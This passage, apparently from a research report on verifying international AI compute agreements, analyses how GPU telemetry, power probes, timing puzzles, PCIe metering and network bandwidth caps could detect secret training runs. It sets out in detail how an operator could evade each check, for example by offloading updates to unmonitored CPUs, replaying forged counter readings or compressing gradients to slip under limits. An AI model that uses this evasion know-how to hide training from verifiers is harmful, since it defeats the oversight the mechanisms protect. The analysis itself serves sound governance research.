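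Some disguises made the CPU work hard as a side effect. Rahman and Tajdari measured this by plugging a desktop computer into a smart plug and comparing the power drawn at the wall with the GPU's reported power. The rest of the computer normally drew 68 to 80 watts during AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under four families of disguises. A wall meter can therefore reveal CPU work that GPU counters miss, but it would not help much with the reference run. Even if two 350-watt CPUs ran at full power for the whole 141 milliseconds of an update, they would add only about 24 watts to the average power of a server whose eight H100s can draw 5,600 watts.

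Offloading matters more with more sensitive instruments, which can detect the optimizer update itself. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and measured the current about 10 million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and it separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They found that the optimizer update distinguishes training most clearly. The update depends on memory speed and needs little arithmetic, so the GPU's current drops briefly while it runs.

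In the hardest disguise Gargiulo and Kulp tried, LoRA updates made up only about 1 percent of the recording and inference filled most of the rest. The classifier detected the training 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that detects the drop in current raised this to at least 98 percent. Moving the update to the CPU removes the event the rule detects. The GPU may sit idle while it waits for new weights, but they designed the rule to ignore an idle GPU, whose current has a different frequency pattern.

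The probe's performance without the update is unknown, because every training recording in the study includes at least one complete update on the GPU. Some signal should remain, since the forward and backward passes also differ from each other in the current, most clearly below 200 Hz. In the reference run, an update of under a millisecond would be hard to see with this rule anyway, because the rule averages the current over 20 milliseconds.

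### What they show when the backward pass moves

Moving the backward pass to ungoverned processors completely removes the training signal from the governed GPUs' telemetry. Those GPUs then run only forward passes, which a good classifier should label as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings were forward passes over batches of the same size as in training, with no text generation, so their classifier was trained to treat almost exactly this work as permitted. The ungoverned processors must do two thirds of the run's arithmetic.

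The energy argument also fails for this split, because unmonitored processors use the extra energy. If the operator moves only the weight gradients, half of the backward pass stays on the governed GPUs, and no published test shows whether a classifier would recognize that half.

In reinforcement learning, even a perfect classifier would report no training on the GPUs that generate rollouts, because they really are running inference.

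A power meter on the whole building could cover unmonitored processors, provided they draw power through it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose looking for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of GPUs compute and then slow down together to exchange gradients, about once a second. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter needs only two readings a second. GPUs in a hidden pool would also have to average gradients in every step, so the rhythm might still be visible if the pool were behind the same meter.

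This evidence is weaker than it looks for runs like the reference run. The method searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but a 4.1-second step repeats at 0.24 cycles a second, which is below that range. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier can extend the search to slower rhythms by analyzing longer stretches of data. The simulation also assumes that the GPUs spend 20 to 45 percent of each step in a low-power phase. The reference run would have a shallower dip in power because it averages most of its gradients during the backward pass. An operator could also put the pool in another building, if it could move the activations there.

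### Conditions for trusting the counters

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader, cloud customers and operators that own their hardware. A customer controls only its own programs, so the cloud company can read the counters itself and trust them. The company can also monitor its own CPUs, so a customer would struggle to hide work by offloading it to the host. An operator that owns the hardware controls all the software on the machine, so it could defeat even an improved classifier by reporting invented numbers or, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, by replaying readings from permitted work while a hidden run continues.

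For this second case, Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions:

- The monitor must read the counters from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware.
- The hardware must sign the readings with its own key and include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that old readings cannot pass as new ones.
- The monitoring program must be attested, including the classifier and the code that computes the features. Otherwise the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

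NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does not meet these three conditions because its telemetry is unsigned. Even if all three held, they would guarantee only that the readings from a governed GPU are true. The counters would still give no information about an unmonitored processor.

An external probe avoids the problem of forged readings because it belongs to the verifier. But someone has to install a probe at every GPU, protect it from tampering and probably keep inspectors on site. The operator can then distort the readings only by changing the work itself, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

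### Probing hardware that nobody trusts

If the operator may have tampered with both the host and the GPU's firmware, the verifier cannot trust any reading from either. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that remain reliable even then. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took, because a GPU that is busy with something else answers late.

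They tested four kinds of puzzle, each aimed at a different part of the GPU:

- a search for an input whose hash is unusually small, which occupies many cores and a lot of memory
- a long chain of squarings, where each needs the result of the one before, so extra cores cannot shorten it
- multiplications of large matrices, which use the same circuits as most AI arithmetic
- a hash computed over a large block of random data, which is fast only if the block is still in the GPU's own memory

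Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles alongside language models of different sizes on T4 and H100 GPUs. Answers arrived later when a model was running, and larger models generally caused longer delays. For the memory puzzle, they placed a 60 GB block on an H100. Moving the block to host memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. A model with 72 billion weights left too little room for the block on the GPU, and the resulting delay made the model detectable.

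These signals show that a GPU is busy or its memory is full, but not whether it is training. In the experiments, the competing work was language model inference. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and give no rates of false alarms or missed detections. The method could help a verifier check that GPUs declared idle are idle, but it adds little where inference is allowed.

Offloading also makes the memory puzzle less effective. A 60 GB block leaves 20 GB free on an 80 GB GPU, and a model streamed from host memory needs only a few gigabytes for its layers. Activations also need space, but the operator can reduce them by using smaller batches.

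An operator who owns ungoverned GPUs could also get around the puzzles by using one of those GPUs to answer in place of a busy governed chip. Monfared and colleagues suggest a check based on tiny rounding differences between GPU models. It would detect an answer from the wrong model but not one from a second H100, a limitation they accept.

The puzzles also burden honest users. The first three used noticeable power and slowed the language models when run continuously. The memory puzzle hardly affected speed, since the verifier sent it only at random moments within two-minute periods, but it occupied most of the GPU's memory the whole time.

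### False alarms and mixed work in a real data center

With a false-positive rate of 3 percent, most alarms are false when only a small share of the GPUs are training. Suppose an operator has 100,000 GPUs and secretly uses 1,024 of them for the reference run. In a given 30-second window, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would correctly flag about 1,013 of the training GPUs and wrongly flag about 3,030 others, so three quarters of the alarms would be false. A GPU that only served users would set off about 88 false alarms a day.

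The verifier can raise the threshold, or wait for alarms in many windows in a row before acting. It can also look for groups of GPUs that trigger alarms together, which suits large training runs. Waiting works well if the errors are random. But if one kind of legitimate work resembles training, more data will not help, because the GPUs doing that work will trigger alarms for as long as they run it.

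Processing prompts may be work of this kind. The model processes a long prompt in one forward pass before it starts to write, and some companies dedicate whole servers to this stage. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200. The classifier trained to resist disguises flagged all the prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4 percent, but it completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the GPU without limits on either.

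Kimpson therefore tried an approach that doesn't need examples of training to learn from. The operator declares what each GPU does, the verifier records the current during that work, and the monitor then flags any current that looks different. In a day of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, usually within about 3 seconds. In a test on earlier recordings, it also flagged every window in which training and inference ran on the GPU at the same time.

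The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate for a busy data center is very uncertain, because the GPU was active for only half an hour of the 8.8. Each kind of declared work also needs its own recordings, preferably from several days. In a rough check, with recordings from only one session, the monitor flagged 29 percent of ordinary text generation on other days. If the operator secretly trains while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to accept training without any sign that something is wrong.

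All these experiments were small. Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, and Gargiulo and Kulp also used one GPU. Rahman and Tajdari used at most one server with eight GPUs, and they did not test a server handling requests from many users at once. They expect training across many servers to be at least as recognizable, because it requires so much communication. That is plausible if the run stays on governed GPUs, but scale does not help the verifier in this way if the run moves its backward pass elsewhere, because the forward passes left on the governed GPUs are nearly the same computation as prompt processing. A classifier adjusted to stop flagging prompt processing would probably stop flagging these forward passes too.

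## Metering the traffic between a GPU and its host

Moving the weight update to the host CPU barely changes most GPU readings, but it adds traffic on the link between the GPU and its host. A verifier could look for this traffic by metering the link. How well this works depends mainly on how many tokens the operator trains on in each step.

### The traffic an offloaded update produces

In each training step, an offloaded update sends 2 bytes of gradient per weight out of the GPU and brings a new 2-byte weight back, so the traffic grows with model size but not with the amount of text processed.

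A single GPU training a model of 10 billion weights in batches of 8,192 tokens exchanges 40 GB with its host each step. If no transfer overlaps with computation, a step over fifth-generation PCIe takes about 2.6 seconds. The link then carries an average of 15 GB a second in both directions combined, or about 12 percent of its capacity in each direction.

In the reference run, 280 GB crosses the host links per step, split across 1,024 GPUs, so each GPU moves only 273 MB. Over 4.1 seconds, that averages 67 MB a second, about 0.1 percent of the link's capacity in one direction.

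The difference comes from the number of tokens per step. With $M$ weights, $B$ tokens per step and $G$ GPUs that each sustain $F$ FLOP a second, each GPU moves $4M/G$ bytes in a step that lasts $6MB/(GF)$ seconds. Ignoring time spent waiting for the CPU, the average rate per GPU is

$$\frac{4M/G}{6MB/(GF)}=\frac{2F}{3B}.$$

Model size and the number of GPUs cancel out. The reference run trains on nearly 500 times as many tokens per step as the single GPU, which makes its traffic much harder to notice.

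Mixture-of-experts models produce more traffic because they have more weights relative to their arithmetic. A model like DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token, would move about 1.2 GB a second per GPU at 4 million tokens per step, or 0.3 GB a second at 16 million.

Real software can also depart from this pattern. Maurya, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Memory Wall*, recorded the PCIe traffic while DeepSpeed trained a 13-billion-weight model on an H100 with the optimizer on the CPU. Each step consisted of two small batches followed by one update. Nothing crossed the link during the forward passes. During the backward passes, data moved in both directions, because DeepSpeed kept the running sum of the gradients in host memory and fetched it to add each new batch's gradients. During the update, the only traffic was the new weights moving to the GPU.

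A verifier looking for exactly one exchange per step would have misread this run, because part of its traffic repeated with every small batch. The operator of the reference run could avoid the repetition by adding up the gradients in spare GPU memory and sending them once per step.

### Cache traffic from ordinary inference

Inference servers also use the host link, most obviously to load a model. When eight GPUs load the 70-billion-weight reference model, each receives 17.5 GB, as much as it would receive in new weights over 128 steps of offloaded training. But loading is a brief, one-way transfer. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes it this way for traffic between servers, and it looks much the same on the host link.

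A harder case is the attention cache, or KV cache. As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. If a user continues a conversation or asks a second question about the same document, the server can reuse the cache. The cache soon fills the GPU's memory, so many operators move it to host memory and fetch it when needed.

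*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the KV cache size for Llama-3.1-70B, which has as many weights as the reference model, as 328 KB per token. In the paper's collection of ChatGPT conversations, about half of the turns followed more than 3,200 tokens of earlier conversation. Restoring the cache for 3,200 tokens on an eight-GPU server sends 131 MB to each GPU, close to the 137 MB of new weights that each GPU in the reference run receives per step.

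| Activity | Out of each GPU | Into each GPU | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloaded update, 10 billion weights on one GPU | 20 GB | 20 GB | every 2.6 s |
| Offloaded update, reference run | 137 MB | 137 MB | every 4.1 s |
| Loading a 70-billion-weight model onto eight GPUs | very little | 17.5 GB | at startup |
| Restoring 3,200 tokens of conversation, same model | very little | 131 MB | when the user writes again |
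| Saving the cache of a 40,000-token prompt, 3-billion-weight model on one GPU | 4.7 GB | very little | while the GPU processes the prompt |

The KV offloading paper measured a sustained transfer rate of 15 GB a second for this data on a server with H100s. When a request reused about 65,000 tokens and added 64 new ones, transfers took up 99 percent of the time before the first word of the answer. *Building py-kvcache* (Kanichai, De Matteis and Trivedi, 2026) measured 24 to 26 GB a second with two caching systems on a smaller GPU with fourth-generation PCIe. These are rates during transfers, and the average over a day would depend on how many requests reuse earlier text. But even the lower figure is more than 200 times the reference run's average, so a server could match that average by restoring caches less than 1 percent of the time.

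There is a limit to how much cache data can leave a GPU, because a GPU can save data only for tokens it has processed. At 400 trillion FLOP a second, a GPU can process about 2,900 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model, which produces at most 0.94 GB of cache. An offloaded update in the reference run sends out only 0.033 GB a second, so it would fit easily within that limit. More generally, if the model stores $b$ bytes of cache per token, the outgoing traffic of an offloaded update, as a share of the most that inference with the same model could produce, is

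$$\frac{F/(3B)}{Fb/(2M)}=\frac{2M}{3Bb}.$$

For the reference run this is about 4 percent. For the single GPU, suppose a 10-billion-weight model stores 150 KB per token. Inference could then send at most 3 GB a second to the host, while the offloaded update sends nearly 8 GB a second, even with pauses for the CPU. High volume is therefore strong evidence of offloading on the single-GPU system. An inference server could exceed the limit by saving the same data repeatedly, but this would serve little purpose because host memory already holds a copy.

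Incoming traffic has no such limit, and it is weak evidence of training even on small systems. Someone serving a model too large for the GPU may keep part of the weights in host memory and fetch them for every request, which can fill the link for hours.

The formula gives different results for mixture-of-experts models. With $M$ as the total number of weights and DeepSeek-V3's compact cache of 70 KB per token, the ratio is 1.6 at 4 million tokens per step, high enough that the outgoing volume alone would look suspicious. At 16 million tokens per step, the ratio falls to 0.4.

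### Rhythm, symmetry and changed weights

If the volume of traffic is inconclusive, a verifier could check its timing. The reference run's traffic would repeat every 4.1 seconds for months, while users send requests at irregular times. Nobody has tested this check on an offloaded update. Rahman and Tajdari read both PCIe rates once a second, but their classifier measured repetition only in GPU activity, power and memory use.

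To find the rhythm of training, the meter has to read the link often enough to tell one step from the next. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, which also read PCIe counters, sampled every 15 seconds, so each sample would combine three or four steps of the reference run. The meter should also count all the bytes transferred since the last reading, because the 137 MB of gradients could cross the link in about 2 milliseconds, and a meter that recorded only the current rate once a second would usually miss them.

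Legitimate cache traffic can also come in regular bursts. The inference program vLLM processes a long prompt in batches of tokens and copies the cache from each batch to the host while the GPU works on the next. When Kanichai and colleagues used a prompt of about 40,000 tokens, vLLM's own caching system made 21 transfers of roughly 220 MB each. Another caching system, LMCache, split the same data into 640 transfers. An operator could also remove the bursts from an offloaded update by using ZeRO-Offload's one-step delay, which would let the gradients and weights cross the link at a steady 33 MB a second each way.

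Comparing the traffic in each direction is a little more useful. A GPU receives more data than it sends when it restores caches, and sends more than it receives when it saves caches that nobody reuses. An offloaded update moves equal amounts both ways in every step if gradients and weights have the same precision. This follows from arithmetic, but no published test has used it to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. Over an hour, a busy server could save and restore similar amounts by chance. An operator could also make the traffic unequal by rounding the gradients to 8 bits or sending meaningless data in one direction. In reinforcement learning, only about 1 percent of the 16-bit weights change in a step, so the host could send back far less data than it receives.

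The most informative sign would be whether the returned data changes the model's weights. Restored cache data goes into memory reserved for the cache and leaves the weights unchanged, while data returned from an offloaded update replaces them. Firmware on the GPU could record how much data arrives in the region that holds the weights, or hash the weights twice, a few seconds apart. The hashes should match if the model is only serving users.

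This is plausible but untested. As with weight snapshots, the firmware must be able to locate the weights. If the operator streams them from host memory, the weights on the GPU change constantly even in honest inference, so the verifier would have to compare each layer with its previous version. Firmware that can do this hardly needs the traffic pattern, though unusual traffic could still trigger a snapshot.

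A compute cap makes metering harder because it permits some training, and compliant training can move activations over the link. In PyTorch's largest test, activation offloading moved 28.8 GB, about 100 times what each GPU in the reference run exchanges per step. A detailed log could separate activations from gradients by their timing, but a simple byte count could not.

### Where a meter could sit

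The traffic is easiest to measure on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists counters for PCIe traffic in both directions, and NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists bytes sent as one of the readings that its data-center monitoring tool exports by default. The second document warns that a listed reading may be unavailable on a particular system. Monfared and colleagues point out that a host with enough control can reset, forge or suppress the counts, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software meter "trivially spoofable". The verifier would therefore need signed readings, as with the other GPU counters.

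Even accurate counts can mix different kinds of traffic. In many servers, the network card also reaches the GPU over PCIe. If the reference run's servers are built this way, averaging gradients between servers would add tens of gigabytes per step to the GPU's count, hiding the 273 MB that goes to and from the host. The firmware would have to count traffic by destination to separate the two.

A verifier could instead put its own meter on the PCIe connection. Research on stealing AI models shows that outsiders can read this traffic. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) explains how an attacker can monitor the bus to learn the size of each copy between CPU and GPU. *Hermes Attack* (2020) describes recording the packets with a PCIe protocol analyzer, even when the host and GPU are each well protected. Some servers connect the GPU through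 a PCIe switch, which could count packets at each port.

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, mentions encrypting PCIe traffic as a defense against such attacks. Encryption would hide the gradients from the verifier, which may reassure an operator with trade secrets. A meter could still count the encrypted data, but it could not detect whether that data changed the weights. The reference run would need a meter for each of its 1,024 GPUs, and inspectors would have to check that no data could bypass the meters by another path.

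A network card with its own processor, known as a DPU, could meter and limit traffic without relying on the host. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a prototype limiter by Amodo that uses such cards. But in an ordinary server, data moving between the GPU and its host CPU doesn't pass through the network card, so the card would miss an optimizer update run on that CPU. It could detect one run on a CPU in another server.

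The NVLink-C2C link inside NVIDIA's combined modules has no practical place to attach an outside meter, but both chips can count the traffic themselves. The Linux kernel documentation describes a CPU-side counter for data arriving from the GPU, and a file in NVIDIA's software toolkit, as distributed by Debian, shows that NVIDIA's profiler can report the data the GPU sends and receives. A verifier could check the two counts against each other, but an operator who controls the software that reads both can make them agree. The reference run's traffic would also use only about 0.015 percent of the link's capacity in one direction.

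### What a cap on the host link would cost

A verifier could limit the link's speed so that offloading the update becomes too slow, rather than look for suspicious traffic. At 1 MB a second in each direction, a GPU in the reference run would need 137 seconds to send its gradients. Each step would take at least 33 times as long, and the 178-day run would last about 16 years.

The operator could lower the required transfer rate by using larger batches or rounding the gradients, or could move the update back to the GPUs. A cap on that rate therefore can't stop training, but it can keep the optimizer state and the update on the governed chip, where attested firmware could log them.

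Inference on plain text needs very little bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU serving DeepSeek-R1 handles at most about 10,000 tokens a second, which is 20 KB a second at 2 bytes per token. The CPU's instructions to the GPU also use the link. Loading the reference model at 1 MB a second would take nearly five hours. For limits between servers, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts or loading models through a server the verifier trusts. Either exception could also apply to the host link.

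A cap this low would make it useless to keep attention caches in host memory, since restoring 3,200 tokens of conversation would take more than two minutes. Honest operators' losses would depend on what they serve. *LMCache* (2025) reports that its caching system, with up to 500 GB of host memory, handled 2.3 to 14 times as many requests as the best alternative at the same response time. Kanichai and colleagues tested a 3-billion-weight model and found that restoring a cache from host memory produced the first word 2.2 times as fast as recomputing it for a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, and nearly 33 times as fast for one of about 80,000.

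Some operators would lose nothing under a cap on this traffic. When Kanichai and colleagues replayed requests from Alibaba's cloud service on an H100, an external cache gave no benefit, because the average request was short enough to recompute quickly and the GPU's own memory held enough of the repeated text. But they used models of 3 and 4 billion weights, which left most of the GPU's 94 GB free for caches. A 70-billion-weight model would leave much less room, so this result probably understates how much a large AI company would lose under a cap.

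A strict cap on this traffic would also hurt applications that store information about each user. *InferScale* (2026) describes a system that can keep 1.8 to 4.8 GB of prepared attention data per conversation in host memory and fetch the relevant parts for each request. In one test, this raised the time to the first word from 62 to 100 milliseconds, a delay few users would notice. Under a strict cap, the operator would have to keep the data on the GPU and could serve fewer users.

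Limiting only outgoing data is an untested variant that would disrupt honest operators less. The server could still load models and restore caches at full speed, but the gradients could not get out. Saving caches would be slow, at about 24 tokens a second for a 70-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. A 65,000-token document would take about 45 minutes to save, which is acceptable if thousands of users then ask about it but too slow to be useful for most private conversations.

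Either cap would also have to cover the GPU's other connections. If the host link is slow but the network is fast, the operator can send the gradients through the network card to CPUs in another server and receive the new weights the same way.

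## Limiting and inspecting traffic between servers

An operator that can't send gradients over the host link can try the network card instead. A verifier could limit that route too, and this would harm honest users less than limiting the host link, because inference needs little traffic between servers. Copies of a model on different servers have to average their gradients in training, but in inference each copy answers its own requests, and little besides text has to pass in and out.

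### From fixed sets to bandwidth limits

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024 that AI chips come in a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but that an owner could not easily connect to other chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart adapt this to chips already in use. Inspectors would slow down the links between groups of chips ("pods") but leave the links inside each pod unchanged. Cameras and visits could confirm that the slow equipment was still in place, without anyone seeing the operator's code, weights or data. However, a government that left the treaty could quickly reinstall the fast equipment.

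One worked example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, on pods of 128 H100s. In training, a pod finishes its share of a step in 6.2 seconds. It then has to send about 810 GB of gradients and receive as much back, or 131 GB a second each way. In inference, the same pod reads about 40,000 tokens a second. Each token takes at most 17 bits, since the vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so the text comes to 85 KB a second, and training needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth in each direction.

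Scher and Thiergart nevertheless put the limit near the bottom of that gap, because an operator can compress gradients and exchange them less often. They assume that each method could cut traffic a hundredfold, which leaves 13.1 MB a second. To make even this reduced traffic take about 100 times longer, they suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) a second.

The same reasoning works for any dense model. Suppose a pod does $P$ FLOP a second, processes $b$ tokens in each step, exchanges gradients every $H$ steps and compresses them by a factor of $c$. With $M$ weights and 2 bytes per gradient, the traffic in each direction is

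$$\frac{2M/c}{6MbH/P}=\frac{P}{3\,c\,b\,H}.$$

Model size cancels out. In the reference run, if each server of eight GPUs holds one copy of the model, $P$ is $3.2\times10^{15}$ and $b$ is 31,250. Without compression, each server must send and receive 34 GB a second.

### A test with four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, joined by a 100-gigabit link. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. For comparison, they ran three kinds of inference: answering text prompts with a 70-billion-weight Llama, generating images, and generating five-second videos.

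Both training runs averaged 2 to 3 GB a second between the servers. Text inference stayed near 10 KB a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB a second, while video generation had longer quiet stretches because each clip takes so much computation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB a second. A short burst could fall between two of their monitor's readings, so for a version that only raises alarms, they add a second threshold of 2 GB an hour.

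The gap between text inference and training traffic is so wide that the details of the test hardly matter. Training traffic was somewhat higher than necessary because the software used ZeRO's third stage across the servers, which moved weights as well as gradients. Heavy inference is harder to keep under the limit. The image test produced one picture every two seconds, so a server producing one a second would probably exceed the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-GPU server running DeepSeek-R1 needs 1.4 MB a second for text alone. They present 1 MB a second as a value for their cluster, and a real limit would have to rise with the size of the pod.

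They report no training times under an enforced limit, but infer from the volume of data that a limit of 1 MB a second would stop training. This inference is convincing for ordinary training but less so for methods designed to send little data.

### Exchanging gradients less often

DiLoCo, the infrequent-averaging method from Rahman's simulations, is the obvious way around a traffic limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the 8-billion-weight model again with one exchange every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle except for bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, which set off the alarm. Under a hard limit of 1 MB a second, sending 100 GB would take 28 hours, while the ordinary run sent its 10 TB in little more than an hour without the limit.

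This run made no attempt to look innocent, though. An operator could also compress the changes and spread them evenly over time. For the reference run, with transfers taking place during computation, the formula gives:

| Exchange of gradients or changes | Rate needed per server, each way | Slowdown at 1 MB/s | Slowdown at 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 34 GB/s | 34,000 times | 270,000 times |
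| Every 500 steps, uncompressed | 68 MB/s | 68 times | 550 times |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 100 times | 3.4 MB/s | 3.4 times | 27 times |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 100 times | 0.68 MB/s | none | 5.5 times |

The run in the last row would fit under the 1 MB limit at full speed. It would send about 2.5 GB an hour, just enough to trigger the hourly alarm, but slightly stronger compression would avoid the alarm too.

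That row probably overstates what the operator could achieve. Scher and Thiergart drew on experiments from 2023 and 2024. With 500 steps between exchanges, a model of 150 million weights trained about as well as with ordinary averaging. A model of 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse at 125 steps, and worse still at 500. Compression by a factor of 117 worked in fine-tuning, an easier test than training from scratch, and Scher and Thiergart warn that multiplying the savings from compression and less frequent exchanges is imprecise. The reference run would also have 128 copies drifting apart between exchanges, and in Rahman's simulator that drift alone can waste most of the computation. The operator would therefore need extra FLOP to reduce its traffic this way. Nobody has published a run of this size under these conditions, and a verifier choosing a limit today has good reason to prefer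 125 KB to 1 MB.

The company Lucid Computing is more optimistic. Its *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that bandwidth limits would make covert training of a model with 60 trillion weights at least 350 times less efficient, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. This is the company's own estimate, for a model it considers about ten times the size of today's largest. It doesn't carry over directly to a run like the reference run.

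Offloading to the host makes DiLoCo easier. Each server has to carry out complete training steps alone, but the reference model's weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 1.12 TB, and eight H100s have only 640 GB of memory. The weights and gradients fit if the optimizer state moves to host memory. The host then has to update all 70 billion weights instead of a 128th of them, which would take 5 to 18 seconds per step at the CPU speeds used earlier. The operator could compensate for the delay by giving each server more text per step, which would also reduce the traffic further. A cap on the host link would therefore strengthen a limit on the network, at least where pods are as small as one server.

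### The limit applied to offloaded training

The table below covers runs that exchange data at every step. It shows how limiting each eight-GPU server to 1 MB per second in each direction would affect the different ways of dividing the work. The first two rows are for the reference run, and the other two are for a model of the same size.

| Work that leaves the governed GPUs | Data on each server's network link | Time at 1 MB/s | Time without a limit |
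|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update, to the server's own CPUs | 140 GB each way per step | 39 hours | 4.1 s |
| Backward pass, to a hidden pool | 700 GB out and 140 GB in per step | 8 days | 4.1 s |
| Training of a side network, to a hidden pool | 10 GB out per 4 million tokens | 2.8 hours | 1.4 s |
| Updates in reinforcement learning, to a hidden pool | 0.1 MB out and 1.4 GB in per update | 23 minutes | 21 minutes, as in INTELLECT-2 |

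Moving the weight update to the local CPU does not help the operator here, because the 128 servers still have to average their gradients first. At 39 hours a step, the run would take about 17,000 years. Limits on network traffic are therefore effective against the kind of offloading that a chip registry and most GPU counters miss. Sending the gradients to CPUs in another server would be subject to the same limit.

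Moving the backward pass is even less practical, and communicating less often wouldn't help, because the volume of activations grows with every token. Even with 4-bit rounding and the activations that are easiest to recompute left out, a server at full speed would need to transfer about 64,000 times as much data as the limit allows. Scher and Thiergart checked the related case of splitting a model between layers, with a few layers on each pod. At 125 KB a second, their example processes 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression made that 100 times faster, it would be about 2,000 times slower than the actual training of Llama.

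The result for the side network is more useful to the verifier, because weight snapshots miss side-network training. The governed chips have to send out intermediate results for every token, and doing so at 1 MB a second would slow them by a factor of about 7,000.

The limit slows reinforcement learning least, because the generators and the hidden trainer exchange only text, scores and changed weights. Under the stricter limit of 125 KB a second, a 1.4 GB update would take 3.1 hours. If the trainer sends an update after every step, 400 steps would take 52 days. If it can wait five steps between updates, as in Song and colleagues' tests, and mostly the same weights change each time, the total could fall to about 10 days. INTELLECT-2's trainer would need about six days without any limit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, the Alignment Forum post that described the 5 percent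 hidden pool, lists uploading new checkpoints as a hurdle but says restrictions on communication are unlikely to slow this kind of training much.

Scher and Thiergart advocate limits but concede that these might not slow training substantially if most of its computation became inference, such as generating text for a model to learn from. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, also advocates, name reinforcement learning and LoRA as methods that could defeat the mechanism and leave both for future work. If LoRA trains 1 percent as many weights as the reference model has, a server must exchange 1.4 GB per step, which the same compression and infrequent averaging would make negligible.

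### Training that stays inside a pod

A limit between pods has no effect on a run that fits into one. At the reference run's speed per GPU, the possible size of such a run depends on the pod:

| GPUs in the pod | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|
| 8 | $1.0\times10^{23}$ |
| 72 | $9.1\times10^{23}$ |
| 128 | $1.6\times10^{24}$ |

Scher and Thiergart's 128-GPU pod could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in 226 days without sending any data outside the pod. It would need nearly four years to complete the reference run. Newer chips are faster, so a pod size that is safe today would allow larger runs after every hardware generation. Fine-tuning rarely needs more than one pod, and neither do the updates in reinforcement learning, which took about 54 GPUs in the earlier example.

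Smaller pods would lower this ceiling but make inference worse. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on eight H100s in 16-bit form, and Scher and Thiergart expect large models to run most efficiently on about 128 chips. Companies also move attention caches between servers. The cache for a 70-billion-weight model takes 328 KB per token, so a link of 1 MB a second could carry the cache for only about three tokens a second, which is too slow for servers to share caches. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test caching, or models spread over many servers as in commercial inference. They also left out scientific work such as weather simulation, which may legitimately need a fast network.

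### Making the limit hold

Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a company's engineers could install software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, though a dishonest operator could easily falsify the readings. They report that a 2026 prototype by Amodo, an engineering company, uses data processing units (DPUs) to limit each tray's traffic (a tray is the drawer in a rack that holds a few GPUs and their host). This is more robust because the host doesn't control the limiter, but the verifier still has to know that each DPU runs the agreed software and that no other cable leaves the tray.

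Scher and Thiergart would enforce the limit with a physical switch that has a slow and a fast setting, placed in view of a camera. The fast setting is needed because Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load at 125 KB a second. Using the fast setting once every 48 hours would solve this. It would hardly help someone training a model from scratch, because the reference run would complete about 42,000 steps between uses. But it could help someone doing reinforcement learning by delivering a complete new model every two days. Loading models only through a server that the verifier trusts would prevent this.

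The operator might also add a connection of its own. Earlier researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights over links of 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone connection. A hidden radio could therefore defeat the scheme, so Scher and Thiergart consider putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They rate the mechanism as highly feasible, needing less than two years of development, and expect that the security problems can be resolved.

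### Recording the traffic

A byte count can't distinguish the answers a company sends to customers from the rollouts it sends to a hidden trainer, because both are text in similar amounts. To tell them apart, the verifier needs evidence about the content, which the operator will want to keep secret.

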